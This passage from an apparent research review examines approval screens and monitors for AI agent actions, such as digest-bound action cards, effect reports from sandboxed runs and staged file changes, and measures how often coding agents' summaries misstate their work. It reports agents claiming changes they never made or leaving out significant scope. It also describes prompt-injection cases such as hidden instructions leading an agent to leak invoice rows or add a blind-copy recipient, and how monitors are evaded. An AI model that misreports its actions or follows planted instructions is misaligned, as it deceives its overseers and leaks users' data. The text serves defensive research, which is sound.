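5. It computes a digest of the result.
6. It renders the card and displays it on the user's phone.
7. If the user approves, the gateway executes the call it stored. If the agent resubmits the call with different values, the digests disagree and nothing runs.

In the notation of the paper, slightly simplified:

descriptor = Canon(call)

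digest = H(descriptor)

Canon stands for the checking, normalising and gathering in steps 2 to 4. It produces a record called the descriptor, which also includes the user, the session and an expiry time. H computes the digest, and in practice an approval attached to a digest covers exactly one descriptor. The card comes from the same descriptor, and different descriptors always produce different cards. So if the user approves a card, the action that runs is the one the card described.

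Kodathala and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols. The check confirmed that an action can run only if the user approved that action, assuming, among other things, that the user decides from the card's trusted fields. Without that assumption, Tamarin found a failure. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the user read the card, or whether the descriptor includes everything that matters about the action.

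For the email, the user's phone would show something like this:

```
SEND to "manager@firm.example", "collector@outside.example"

  ! 2 recipients
  ! First message to "collector@outside.example"

Arguments
  to        "manager@firm.example"        recipient
  bcc       "collector@outside.example"   recipient
  subject   "Weekly report"               text
  body      "Sales rose slightly in..."   text   [show all]

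[+] Agent's explanation (untrusted)
```

The card's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the action, so the blind copy appears in the most prominent line. The gateway also flags recipients the user hasn't dealt with before. Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so the word "true" in a message can't look like a setting that is switched on. The agent may have chosen the argument names, so they appear only in their own section and never as headings. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them, and warns about inline code (a program written out inside an argument). The agent's explanation stays collapsed until the user opens it.

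The first-time flag is useful because it adds a fact that isn't in the call. But it appears both for a stranger who shouldn't get the report and for a new client who should, and someone who writes to new clients all day will see it constantly.

To compare displays, Kodathala and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, to create 609 pairs of a user's task and a harmful action. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task. When a simulated reviewer saw only the agent's description, 54% of the harmful actions went through. With the card, 3% went through, all of them actions the gateway allowed without asking for approval, such as fetching a web page. In a separate test with 15 language models as reviewers, every model caught more harmful actions when shown the card.

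The simulated reviewer compared every detail of the card with the correct action and never made a mistake, so the 3% shows only that the cards contained enough information to refuse the harmful actions. Human reviewers would miss some of that information. The cards didn't get in the way of ordinary work in the simulation, where the agent completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts each.

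Showing the card on a phone instead of the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. The two performed the same in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed only because the computer version didn't offer to approve similar actions in future. However, the experiments never tested interference with the computer's display, which is the main danger a phone would protect against.

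### Actions on a web page

The gateway relies on tools that come with a schema. An agent in a browser has no such schema, because it fills in forms and presses buttons on pages that anyone may have written. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) build the card from the page's form instead.

When the agent is about to submit a form, fixed code reads the form and records the kind of action, the website that will receive the data, the recipient, the amount and any file. It then looks for the recipient and the amount in the user's typed request, and the card shows whether they came from the user or from the page. The card shows a warning if the user asked to pay $20 and the form contains 2000, or if the user asked only for information, such as a summary of reviews, and the agent tries to submit a form.

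The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't alter it, and "Deny" is the most prominent button. Just before the data leaves the browser, the code compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the action if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the design on 24 web pages, 13 with an attack and 11 with a legitimate task. They ran 293 trials on five openly available models, including trials under the three conditions below.

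| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Card built from the form | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The test used a simulated user instead of people, and it refused every card with a warning. The 0% means the code caught every harmful submission the agents attempted, either by putting a warning on the card or, when the recipient changed after approval, by stopping the submission at the final comparison. It doesn't show that a person would have noticed a warning or acted on it. The comparison with the button's label is more informative, because it shows how often the label alone gave the simulated user no reason to refuse.

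The simulated user also never blocked a legitimate task, but Irshad and colleagues had designed the tasks so that a correct system wouldn't block them. In each task, either the form had no outside recipient or the user had supplied the details. Many real requests leave those details out. If someone asks an agent to "pay this month's electricity bill", the amount is on the bill, not in the request, so under the published rule the card would carry a warning. If ordinary bills trigger warnings, people may learn to ignore them.

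The published procedure also stores only one recipient. If a form has two address fields, the second address the code reads replaces the first. With the blind-copy email, the user would see either the manager's address or the stranger's, depending on the order of the fields, and would probably approve if it were the manager's. Irshad and colleagues could fix this by listing every recipient, as the gateway does.

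### Actions in a command line

Commands have even less structure than web forms. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, sets out what an approval screen for a coding agent should achieve, and calls the goal "consent integrity". It has four conditions:

- The user sees a description that trusted code computes from the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as connections to the internet, use of passwords, permanent deletion, and changes outside the project folder.
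- The description and the user's answer travel through a channel that the agent can't write to.
- No other action runs under the approval.

Weng accepts that no program can fully satisfy the second condition, because some actions, such as running a compiled program, are too hard to decode. In the achievable version, the code must report what it can work out and label everything else "uninspectable" or high-risk. It must never present an action as safe just because it found nothing wrong.

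Given the command `python3 setup.py`, Weng's prototype opens `setup.py` and analyses the code inside. If the file does only simple, limited things, the command runs without a prompt. If the file connects to the internet or writes outside the project folder, the card shows this. The prototype also tracks files during a session, so it can warn when the agent is about to run a file it downloaded earlier.

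The drawback is a very large number of prompts, because the prototype would interrupt the user for each command it marks uninspectable. Weng tried it on 28,798 ordinary commands from tldr, a collection of usage examples, and it marked 87.0% of them uninspectable. On 1,330 documented ways of misusing common programs, it let 10.0% through without a prompt.

Both error rates depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. Adding a program removes the prompts for its everyday uses but also lets some of its misuses through. Every misuse that the prototype missed involved a program on the list. Weng argues that fixed code can't avoid this tradeoff if it examines only the commands.

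The 87.0% probably overstates how often a developer would see a prompt. It counts each example once, while developers run a few familiar commands repeatedly. The examples also lack the surrounding project, whose files and history the prototype could use to clear a command. But even half that rate would be far too high for people who already approve almost everything. A card that labels a command uninspectable also gives the reviewer little basis for a decision.

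Weng's evaluation had no human participants either. The prototype analyses commands and binds approvals to them, but Weng assumed that the protected channel exists and that the agent can't act without going through the checker.

### Who writes the labels

Fixed code can label a value only if someone has specified what the value means. Cryptocurrency wallet makers have already run into this problem. An earlier standard, EIP-712, let wallets display named fields instead of a string of raw data. Trail of Bits calls this a step forward but not enough.

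Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024) explain in *ERC-7730* that a function's name may not tell a user what the transaction does, because programmers often name functions for other programmers. They add that the same number could be an amount, a percentage or a date, and that to display an amount properly, a wallet needs to know its currency and where the decimal point goes.

Their proposed standard, which is still a draft, asks the developers of each application to write a file explaining how to display its transactions. For a simple transfer, the file gives the purpose "Send", the labels "Amount" and "To", a format for each value, and a sentence with gaps:

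Send {value} to {to}

The wallet fills in the gaps with values from the transaction and displays, for example, "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". This is as short as an agent-written summary, but the amount and the recipient come directly from the data the user is about to sign. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on ethereum.org, shows the alternative layout for a currency exchange, with one line each for the action, the amount sent, the minimum amount received and the service that carries out the exchange.

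The file can also supply labels for unusual values. When a user gives an application permission to spend a token, an extremely large limit can appear as "Unlimited" instead of a very long number. Such a label might lead fewer people to sign a request for unlimited spending like the one that 40% of Qin and Duan's participants would have signed, although nobody in that study saw one.

A wallet must check that the file belongs to the contract (the program on the blockchain) that the transaction calls. If the file has no entry for the function being called, the wallet should display something like "Unknown function" with the raw values, and must not use a description from another source. An approval screen for agents could follow the same rule for unknown tools.

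The amounts and addresses come from the transaction, but the developer chose the word "Send", so a wallet has to trust whoever wrote the file. In a public discussion of the proposal, *EIP-7730*, one contributor wrote, "Descriptor is just data. Trust comes from attestation." An attestation here is a signed statement by someone else vouching for the file. Another contributor wanted wallets to distinguish a file that nobody has vouched for from one that was removed because the contract turned out to be malicious.

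Even a trustworthy file can leave out something important. One of the standard's examples covers a payment to many people, and it displays the first recipient and the number of recipients. Applied to the payroll with 200 salaries and one payment to a stranger, it would show one employee's address and the number 201. The example is meant to explain the syntax, and a developer could list everyone. But the developer decides what to show, and the user who approves the payment may not know about that decision.

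The same division of labour could apply to agents' tools. The company that publishes a calendar tool knows which argument invites other people, and could write one display file for all agent products. Kodathala and colleagues found in their audit that nearly every framework currently leaves this work to each team that builds an agent.

### Which fields belong at the top

A phone screen has room for only a few prominent lines, so someone has to decide which fields are risky. The designs above suggest roughly these choices.

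| Action | At the top | Further down |
|---|---|---|
| Email | every recipient, including copies; which recipients are new; attachments | subject and body |
| Payment | the payee's account as well as the name; amount and currency | reference or memo |
| File change | full path; deletions; anything outside the project folder | the rest of the diff |
| Access rights | who gains access, to what, at what level and until when | the stated reason |

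Kodathala and colleagues' rules for standing approvals imply a ranking of the fields by risk. A user who approves an action can also approve similar ones in advance. In those later actions, the amount may change up to a limit and some of the text may change, but the recipient, account, file path and web address must stay the same. This makes sense because the limit caps the damage from a wrong amount, while a wrong recipient can turn a routine email into a leak.

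For access rights, the end date matters as much as the name. A card that reads "Give Priya access to the accounts folder" looks the same whether the access lasts an hour or forever. Course slides from UT Austin recommend showing an action's timing and its preconditions, the facts that must still hold when it runs. In their example, an agent publishes a make-up quiz, and the approval lists the student, the opening and closing times, and the condition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

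Highlighting has a cost, because attention to one field comes at the expense of others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers who see a plain list of fields notice half of all problems, wherever they are. Moving the recipients to the top raises the chance of noticing a bad recipient to 90%, but lowers the chance of noticing anything else to 30%. If *w* is the share of bad emails in which the recipient is the problem, then

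caught = 0.9*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

If the recipient is the problem in 60% of bad emails, emphasising it raises the share reviewers catch from 50% with the plain list to 66%. If it is the problem in only 20%, they catch 42%, which is worse than with the plain list. Emphasising the recipient helps only when it is the problem in more than a third of bad emails. A designer who doesn't know where agents go wrong can easily make the screen worse by emphasising the wrong field.

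Leaving fields out altogether is riskier. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulation, a reviewer that sometimes overlooked differences, such as a slightly altered address, let through 20% of harmful actions when shown only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when shown the full card. For a reviewer that never overlooked anything, the figures were 5% and 3%. This much smaller gap suggests that many of the extra fields helped by giving an inattentive reviewer a second chance to notice something wrong. For example, an unfamiliar subject line may make a person look again at the address.

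Users can also choose the risky fields themselves. This helps because they know things the designer of the email card doesn't, such as that a particular tax form is sensitive. In *Options, Not Clicks*, the 16 participants could type a limit, such as never sending that form to other people, and the software enforced it while a real agent worked. The software also asked again whenever an action went beyond what the participant had allowed. Fifteen of the 16 preferred this system to the usual choice of "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". That result only measures what people liked, and most people probably won't think of every limit in advance.

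### What the fields leave out

If a tool has no schema, the gateway can't determine whether "Northgate" is a payee, a folder or a comment, so it can't put the payee at the top of the card. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway always requires approval in such cases and marks the card, which is safe but leaves the reviewer with something close to the raw call.

Free text is a problem even when the schema is complete. The body of an email is a single field, and a card can display it but can't highlight the sentence that promises a customer a refund. A person or another model has to find that sentence, and a model can get it wrong. The UT Austin example replaces the quiz questions with a digest, which ensures that nobody can change them after approval but doesn't let a teacher judge whether they are any good.

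Inline code is text that a computer will execute, so one argument can contain a whole program. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes treating such text separately from ordinary fields. Its gate requires authorisation for the exact effect of anything the receiving system will interpret, such as a database query. A general permission to use the database therefore doesn't cover every possible query, but someone still has to work out what each query does.

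A card built from the call alone can also miss facts stored elsewhere. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that the same approved call can have a different effect once the system expands an alias, fills in a default value or moves into a different state. Suppose the agent addresses an email to `team@firm.example`, a mailing list that somebody added a contractor to last week. The card shows one familiar recipient, but the contractor would also receive the email.

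Software deployments routinely have this problem. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied 20 public projects in which the file a reviewer would approve leads to other files that the deployment also reads. Of 542 saved changes that affected any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged, so a card showing only that file would have looked the same before and after. In one project, a one-line edit to another file was enough to reduce the number of human approvals for high-risk changes from one to zero.

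Hossen proposes binding the approval to every file the deployment reads. The list of files should come from a source the checker can verify, such as the deployment tool's own record of its inputs. When Hossen asked two coding agents to make the list, they computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 attempts, but they sometimes listed different files for the same task. Two of the lists for one kind of deployment left out all the files that define what the deployment creates. With the full list, a standing approval would need renewing after about one saved change in ten, which seems tolerable.

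Sometimes an action is harmful because of what the agent did earlier, and the harm doesn't show in any field or in any file that the action reads. Hossain and colleagues describe actions that are permitted in isolation but complete a workflow the user has forbidden. Suppose a firm tells its agent never to send client names outside the company. On Monday the agent copies some names into `notes.txt`, which is allowed. On Tuesday it proposes to email `notes.txt` to a regular supplier. The card correctly shows a known recipient and a small attachment, and neither triggers a warning. To refuse, the reviewer would have to know where the file's contents came from.

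## The case for describing what the action will bring about

In the `notes.txt` example, the card described the email correctly but left out the file's history. A consequence statement is meant to supply this kind of missing information when an action looks harmless in both the agent's summary and the exact call.

Hossain and colleagues use an accounting task to illustrate the problem. An agent has to reconcile supplier invoices, and the user has told it to send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

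The summary "Send the report to the auditor" would be faithful. A card built from the call would show a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. The reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the attachment with the copying several steps earlier and with the restriction in the user's first message. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of problem a cumulative violation. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, the reviewer can see the problem in the call itself.

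A careful user could still open the attachment and see the rows, but this check gets weaker once the agent has reworked the data. *ChainCaps* (2026) describes restricted values that an agent transforms, mixes with other values or rewrites before they reach a place they shouldn't. A reviewer looking at a table of average prices can't tell whether the agent calculated them from a public catalogue or from confidential contracts.

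Actions that are each permitted can also exceed a limit when added together. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) ran an openly available model, Qwen3-30B, on a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every single disclosure was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 violations in 60 runs, while a guard that kept a running total left none. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so how often this happens depends on the agent.

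### How the Cumulative Consent Ledger works

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, along with a monitor that supplies its evidence.

1. A recorder logs every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's description of what it did.
2. A tracker keeps a graph of which data each file came from.
3. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the action's effect and compares it with the user's restriction.
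4. The monitor returns a verdict: allowed, violation or unknown.
5. The screen displays the effect and the events behind it. A gate can also block the action, and it binds any approval to the arguments the user reviewed.

The tracker in step 2 follows a cautious rule. If the agent writes a file *z′* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

L(*z′*) ⊇ L(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ L(*z*ₖ)

L stands for a file's ancestry, so the new file inherits the ancestry of every input, even one the agent copied nothing from. This prevents the tracker from missing sensitive data, but ancestry alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case. A correct file of totals also descends from the raw rows, because the agent has to read the rows to add them up. The monitor must also establish what the agent did with the rows, so it checks "summary totals only" against the recorded steps that produced the file.

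The monitor returns "unknown" whenever the record of an action's history is incomplete, so missing evidence never counts as permission. If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the effect breaks the restriction and "allowed" otherwise.

Four principles determine what the reviewer sees. In the invoice case, they work out like this:

- **Restate the user's restriction.** The top of the screen quotes the user's original instruction word for word.
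- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder.
- **State the combined effect.** Just above the buttons, the screen reads "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that sending it would transfer it to the approved auditor.
- **Link every claim to evidence.** The screen highlights the events that support the statement, and the reviewer can open them. Any gaps in the evidence appear as gaps.

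In Hossain and colleagues' user study, 20 of the 80 participants used a screen that described what the agent's action would do but left out the monitor's verdict. They decided themselves whether that outcome would break the restriction.

### How often the monitor is right

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where an agent's next action would break the user's restriction. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At another 120 points where the next action was harmless, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. A gate that blocked both flagged and "unknown" actions would have stopped 113 of the 120 violations and seven of the 120 harmless actions.

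The monitor flagged 38 of the 40 local violations (95.0%), but cumulative violations were harder to detect. Hossain and colleagues also removed parts of the monitor and tested it under worse conditions to see what its performance depends on.

| Version of the test | Cumulative violations flagged (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete monitor | 69 (86.2%) | 5 |
| Without links showing where data came from | 48 (60.0%) | 6 |
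| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 (20.0%) | 3 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 (37.5%) | 15 |
| Attacks adapted to the monitor | 60 (75.0%) | 5 |
| Incomplete records | 51 (63.8%) | 8 |

The drop to 20.0% is good evidence that the history matters, since a monitor without it missed most of the cumulative violations. The user's restriction also matters, because without it the monitor could only react to actions that seemed sensitive in general. It therefore missed more violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

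When used as a gate, the monitor prevented most of the harm before any person was involved. An agent running on the small model Llama-3.1-8B carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs that contained an attack with the gate off, and in 6 with it on. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks with the gate off, and 100 with it on. Results with a second small model were similar.

In ordinary use, where few actions are bad, most of the monitor's warnings would be false. Suppose again that an agent prepares 1,000 actions and ten of them deserve refusal. At the rates above, the monitor would flag about nine of the ten, along with about 41 of the 990 harmless actions, so fewer than one in five of the roughly 50 warnings would be real. The monitor would still be much better than summaries that fail on exactly the ten bad actions, but there would be enough false warnings to teach people to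 click through them. The rates are also uncertain, because the 240 test points are scripted variants of only 24 pairs of scenarios.

Incomplete records are probably the biggest practical problem. The recorder has to observe every tool, and many agents use outside services that report little about what they do. When records were incomplete and the gate blocked anything unknown, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks.

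### Running the command before approving it

The Ledger's monitor has to predict what the next action will do. When the action is a command, software can determine its effects by running it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, which runs the command and reports the results to an approver. The approver is a second language model, but a person could read the same report.

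A user might run the command `make clean && make` to clear out old build files and recompile a program. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. It could delete only the `build` folder in one project, but the source code and its entire history in another. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which of these will happen.

Caper handles each command in five steps:

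1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works with the network switched off.
2. It runs the command there, logs the command's requests to the operating system, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the log into an effects report. The report covers lasting changes to files (with short diffs), attempts to connect to a network, output, and reads of protected files such as those holding passwords.
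4. The approver reads the report together with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and answers "allow" or "block".
5. If the answer is "allow", Caper keeps the state the command has already produced and passes the output to the agent. If it is "block", Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try something safer.

An allowed command runs only once, so the effects in the report are the ones Caper keeps. This is a stronger binding than a digest of the command, which would be identical in both projects.

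The reports have a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw logs. In one recorded case, an agent ran a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. The report showed that the script read a file of passwords and then tried to connect to outside addresses, and the approver blocked it. The report links data to an effect when the same process read the data first, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the script tried to send the passwords.

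Wu and colleagues first tested Caper on SABER, a benchmark in which the obvious way of carrying out a request often causes harm. Without an approval step, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. The best of six existing systems, Claude Code's auto mode, reduced this to 14.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. The agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% without an approval step. Caper also blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. Many of those blocks were presumably right, but a person would find that many interruptions tiring.

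The second benchmark is more informative about consequence statements. Zhong and colleagues had built small projects in which a routine command has a destructive side effect. Wu and colleagues extended these into 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless version that had the same request and command, so that only the code inside the tool differed. They then varied what the approver model could see.

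| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The predictions came from the same model, which read the command and the files it referred to. The approver prevented slightly more harm with these predictions than with the observed effects, but it still blocked most of the harmless twins, including every twin whose tool was a compiled program that the model couldn't read. A guessed consequence statement can make reviewers cautious without helping them tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

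When Wu and colleagues removed the diffs from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, and all of the increase came from tools that overwrote a file. A list of changed files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwritten file only as one whose size has changed.

Caper observes a single run, so it can miss a program that delays its damage or behaves well when it detects a sandbox. Wu and colleagues didn't test against such programs. They also acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. This resembles the invoice problem, and Caper is less suited to it than the Ledger. If one command builds `report.csv` and the next tries to send it, the second report lists what the second process read, but not where the rows came from. The approver would have to work that out from the conversation.

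### Staging the changes until the end

Zhong and colleagues let the agent run commands first and leave most of the user's decisions until the work is finished. They built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if its changes had been applied, so it can keep working.

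After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. When the work is done, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS stops a command that tries to read a sensitive file and asks the user about that file by name. If a malicious package tries to read the user's login key during a routine build, YoloFS asks the user about the key instead of the build command. On the 112 routine tasks that Zhong and colleagues used to count prompts, Claude Code needed input from the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it.

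Claude Code was also tested with YoloFS on the 11 projects with hidden side effects, where the ordinary version had allowed damage in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. For example, one deployment script deleted the source folder, and Claude Code mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The changes were still pending, so a user could have rejected them, but no real users took part. So a reviewer can have an accurate list of consequences and still misjudge them.

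An agent is also a poor reviewer of its own commands. Wu and colleagues reproduced the part of YoloFS that shows an agent its changes, and ran it on their 102 dangerous tasks. In 36 of them the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended with damaged files. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for Caper, whose approver is separate from the agent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because it counts damage that a user could still have discarded at the final review. But after a long session that review may cover hundreds of changes, which gives it the same weaknesses as any long diff.

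### Why trust this summary more than the agent's?

A consequence statement is also a summary, because it leaves things out and its wording is selective. It deserves more trust mainly because its errors have different causes from those in the agent's summary. A hidden instruction that corrupts both the agent's action and its summary doesn't change the recorder's log, and the Ledger's monitor doesn't use the agent's description or make extra calls to a language model. The reviewer can also open the events on which the statement is based, whereas an agent's summary usually comes with nothing to check it against.

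The separation isn't perfect because Caper's effects reports include material from the files and programs under review, such as diffs, where an attacker could plant text to influence the approver. Wu and colleagues tell the approver model to treat the whole report as evidence, not instructions, but they didn't test attacks on that model.

A statement can also be wrong with no attacker involved. The Ledger's monitor missed seven of 120 violations, and it would not have warned the reviewer about those. Hossain and colleagues call a consequence summary "a new point of trust" and warn that a confident but incorrect one could produce overreliance, where people accept a wrong output without checking it. The links to evidence are meant to prevent this, but they work only if people open them. Hossain and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, a test that gives people deliberately wrong statements.

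Pandey and colleagues identify a kind of leak that no record of a single run can reveal. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. If one busy slot is an ordinary meeting, it offers 10 o'clock. If the same slot is a confidential job interview, it offers 11 o'clock, although the user is free at the same times in both cases. The choice of time now depends on the secret. In simplified notation, the assistant should satisfy this rule for any two calendars *c* and *c′*:

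if F(*c*) = F(*c′*), then offer(*c*) = offer(*c′*)

F is the pattern of free and busy times. A single run has only one calendar and one offer, so it can't break the rule. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore catch none of these leaks. A monitor could instead block every message the assistant sends after reading the calendar's details, but that would stop nearly all the legitimate ones too.

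A consequence statement such as "This offers your team 11 o'clock" would be true and complete but wouldn't help a reviewer spot a leak. This limits the approach, though the problem may not be pressing. Pandey and colleagues looked for such leaks in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none.

### Effects that nobody can rehearse

Caper and YoloFS can reverse a command because its effects stay on the computer. An agent can't try out an email and then take it back. *Atomix* (2026), which proposes a similar system for tool calls, notes that a later corrective action "cannot prevent an irreversible send". For example, asking the auditor to delete the raw rows doesn't undo the disclosure.

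Caper switches off the network and reports attempts to connect, so its report is incomplete for any command that depends on a reply. If a program is meant to download instructions and carry them out, the download fails and the approver never sees what the program would have done next.

The alternative is to hold the message back and examine it first. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarizes them and drafts a message to the engineers' Slack channel. The paper's system, also called Cordon, puts the message in an outbox and records that it came from the summary, which came from the logs. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy. Cordon then checks the message, its origin and the file changes together, and either releases the message and keeps the changes or cancels both.

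Cordon treats the summary as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it. That guards against an agent that disguises the key, but it could also delay a legitimate description of the outage. Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, all of which caused a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Cordon stopped all 45, while stand-ins for existing defenses stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. However, Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds.

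A reviewer looking at an email in an outbox can see the recipients, the text, the attachments and where the data came from. This would be enough to catch the invoice rows, but it wouldn't show what happens after delivery, such as the auditor forwarding the file to a colleague.

Holding messages until the end of a task also fails when the agent needs a reply to continue. If it has to ask a supplier for a price before placing an order, the email must go out before the order exists, so nobody can review the two together. A consequence statement for that email can cover what it discloses and to whom, but not the order the agent will propose once the supplier replies.

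## How often agents' summaries are wrong or leave something out

An agent's summary can leave out a blind copy or a deleted login limit. The best measurements of how often such omissions happen come from coding agents. Software projects often keep both the agent's description and the change itself, so researchers can compare the two.

### Four causes

An agent may describe its plan instead of its final action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places in a program. In one of them, a button on a chart, it had added some supporting code but not the tooltip. Similarly, an agent could summarize an email as "Send the report to your manager", then add a blind-copy recipient while filling in the fields and leave the summary unchanged.

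A summary has to be shorter than what it describes, so the agent may also leave out something important. In an experiment on simulated office tasks (Chu, 2026, *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*), a colleague approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's notes recorded the approval but not the withdrawal.

Sometimes the agent misunderstands the task, which affects both its action and its summary. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a card in a program to display the reason for an error. The agent edited a list on the settings page by mistake, then reported that the reason would appear on the card. Similarly, an agent that confuses two merchants called Northgate Supplies would prepare a payment to the wrong one and describe it as a payment to the right one.

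Finally, the agent may repeat something it has read. Some of Chu's tasks included remarks from people who had no authority to approve anything, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs programs on a schedule). Agents then wrote in their notes that the change was allowed, though no attacker was involved.

Asking the agent to reread its final call before describing it would help with some of these errors. It should expose the blind copy, for example. But an agent that has confused the two merchants could reread the account number and still think it is the right one.

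### What agents claim in pull requests

A pull request resembles a staged action, because the proposed change waits until someone accepts it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and gave each description a score between 0 and 1 for how well it matched the change:

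s = 0.3*s*<sub>s</sub> + 0.4*s*<sub>f</sub> + 0.3*s*<sub>t</sub>

The first term, *s*<sub>s</sub>, measures whether the description's length suits the size of the change. *s*<sub>f</sub> measures whether the agent modified the kinds of file it mentions, and *s*<sub>t</sub> measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as fixing a bug. Gong and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.61 using 600 pull requests they had labelled by hand, and counted any description that scored below it as strongly inconsistent.

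By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were strongly inconsistent, with large differences between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Strongly inconsistent | Accepted when consistent | Accepted when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 87.2% | 62.5% |
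| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 58.3% | 45.5% |
| All five | 23,247 | 406 (1.7%) | 80.0% | 28.3% |

Of 432 descriptions that researchers judged partly or wholly misaligned, 45.4% claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change by leaving out something significant, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or incomplete text.

For approval, understated scope is usually the more serious problem because the agent does more than the reviewer agreed to, as with the blind copy and the deleted login limit. When an agent claims a change it hasn't made, the work is incomplete, and someone may have to ask for the rest. There are exceptions, such as when an agent writes "Back up the customer table, then delete it" but the command contains no backup. In that case, the false claim is what would persuade someone to approve the deletion.

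Understated scope may also be more common than 22.0% suggests. Gong and colleagues' score had flagged 374 of the 974 pull requests they labelled by hand, and it is better at detecting claims of unmade changes than omissions. It can detect an agent that claims to have added tests without touching a test file, but it detects an omission mainly when the description is too short for the size of the change. Copilot also skews the totals towards unmade changes, which 74.0% of its misaligned descriptions claimed. Understated scope accounted for 52.8% of Cursor's misaligned descriptions, 41.9% of Codex's and 41.0% of Devin's.

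### Why 1.7% isn't the rate of misleading summaries

Gong and colleagues counted partly aligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated the 1.7%. That is reasonable if the aim is to find plainly wrong descriptions. But if an email to your manager also goes to a stranger, the description "Send the report to your manager" would probably count as partly aligned and so be left out of the 1.7%.

The score also missed many of the cases it was meant to find. On the 600 labelled pull requests, its recall was 0.548, meaning that it found only about 55% of the clearly misaligned descriptions. Its precision was 0.742, so about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not clearly misaligned. If those rates held for the whole collection, the number of clearly misaligned descriptions would be about

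406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550

That is 2.4% of the total. The correction is rough because the 600 aren't a typical sample. Gong and colleagues chose them to cover the full range of scores. The correction still leaves out every partly aligned description.

The score doesn't measure whether the description matches what the code does. The description of the login edit left out the deleted limit, but the edit would probably still pass on all three counts. Both the description and the edit are short, the description doesn't mention any type of file that the agent left unchanged, and its wording suits a small settings change.

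### The acceptance gap

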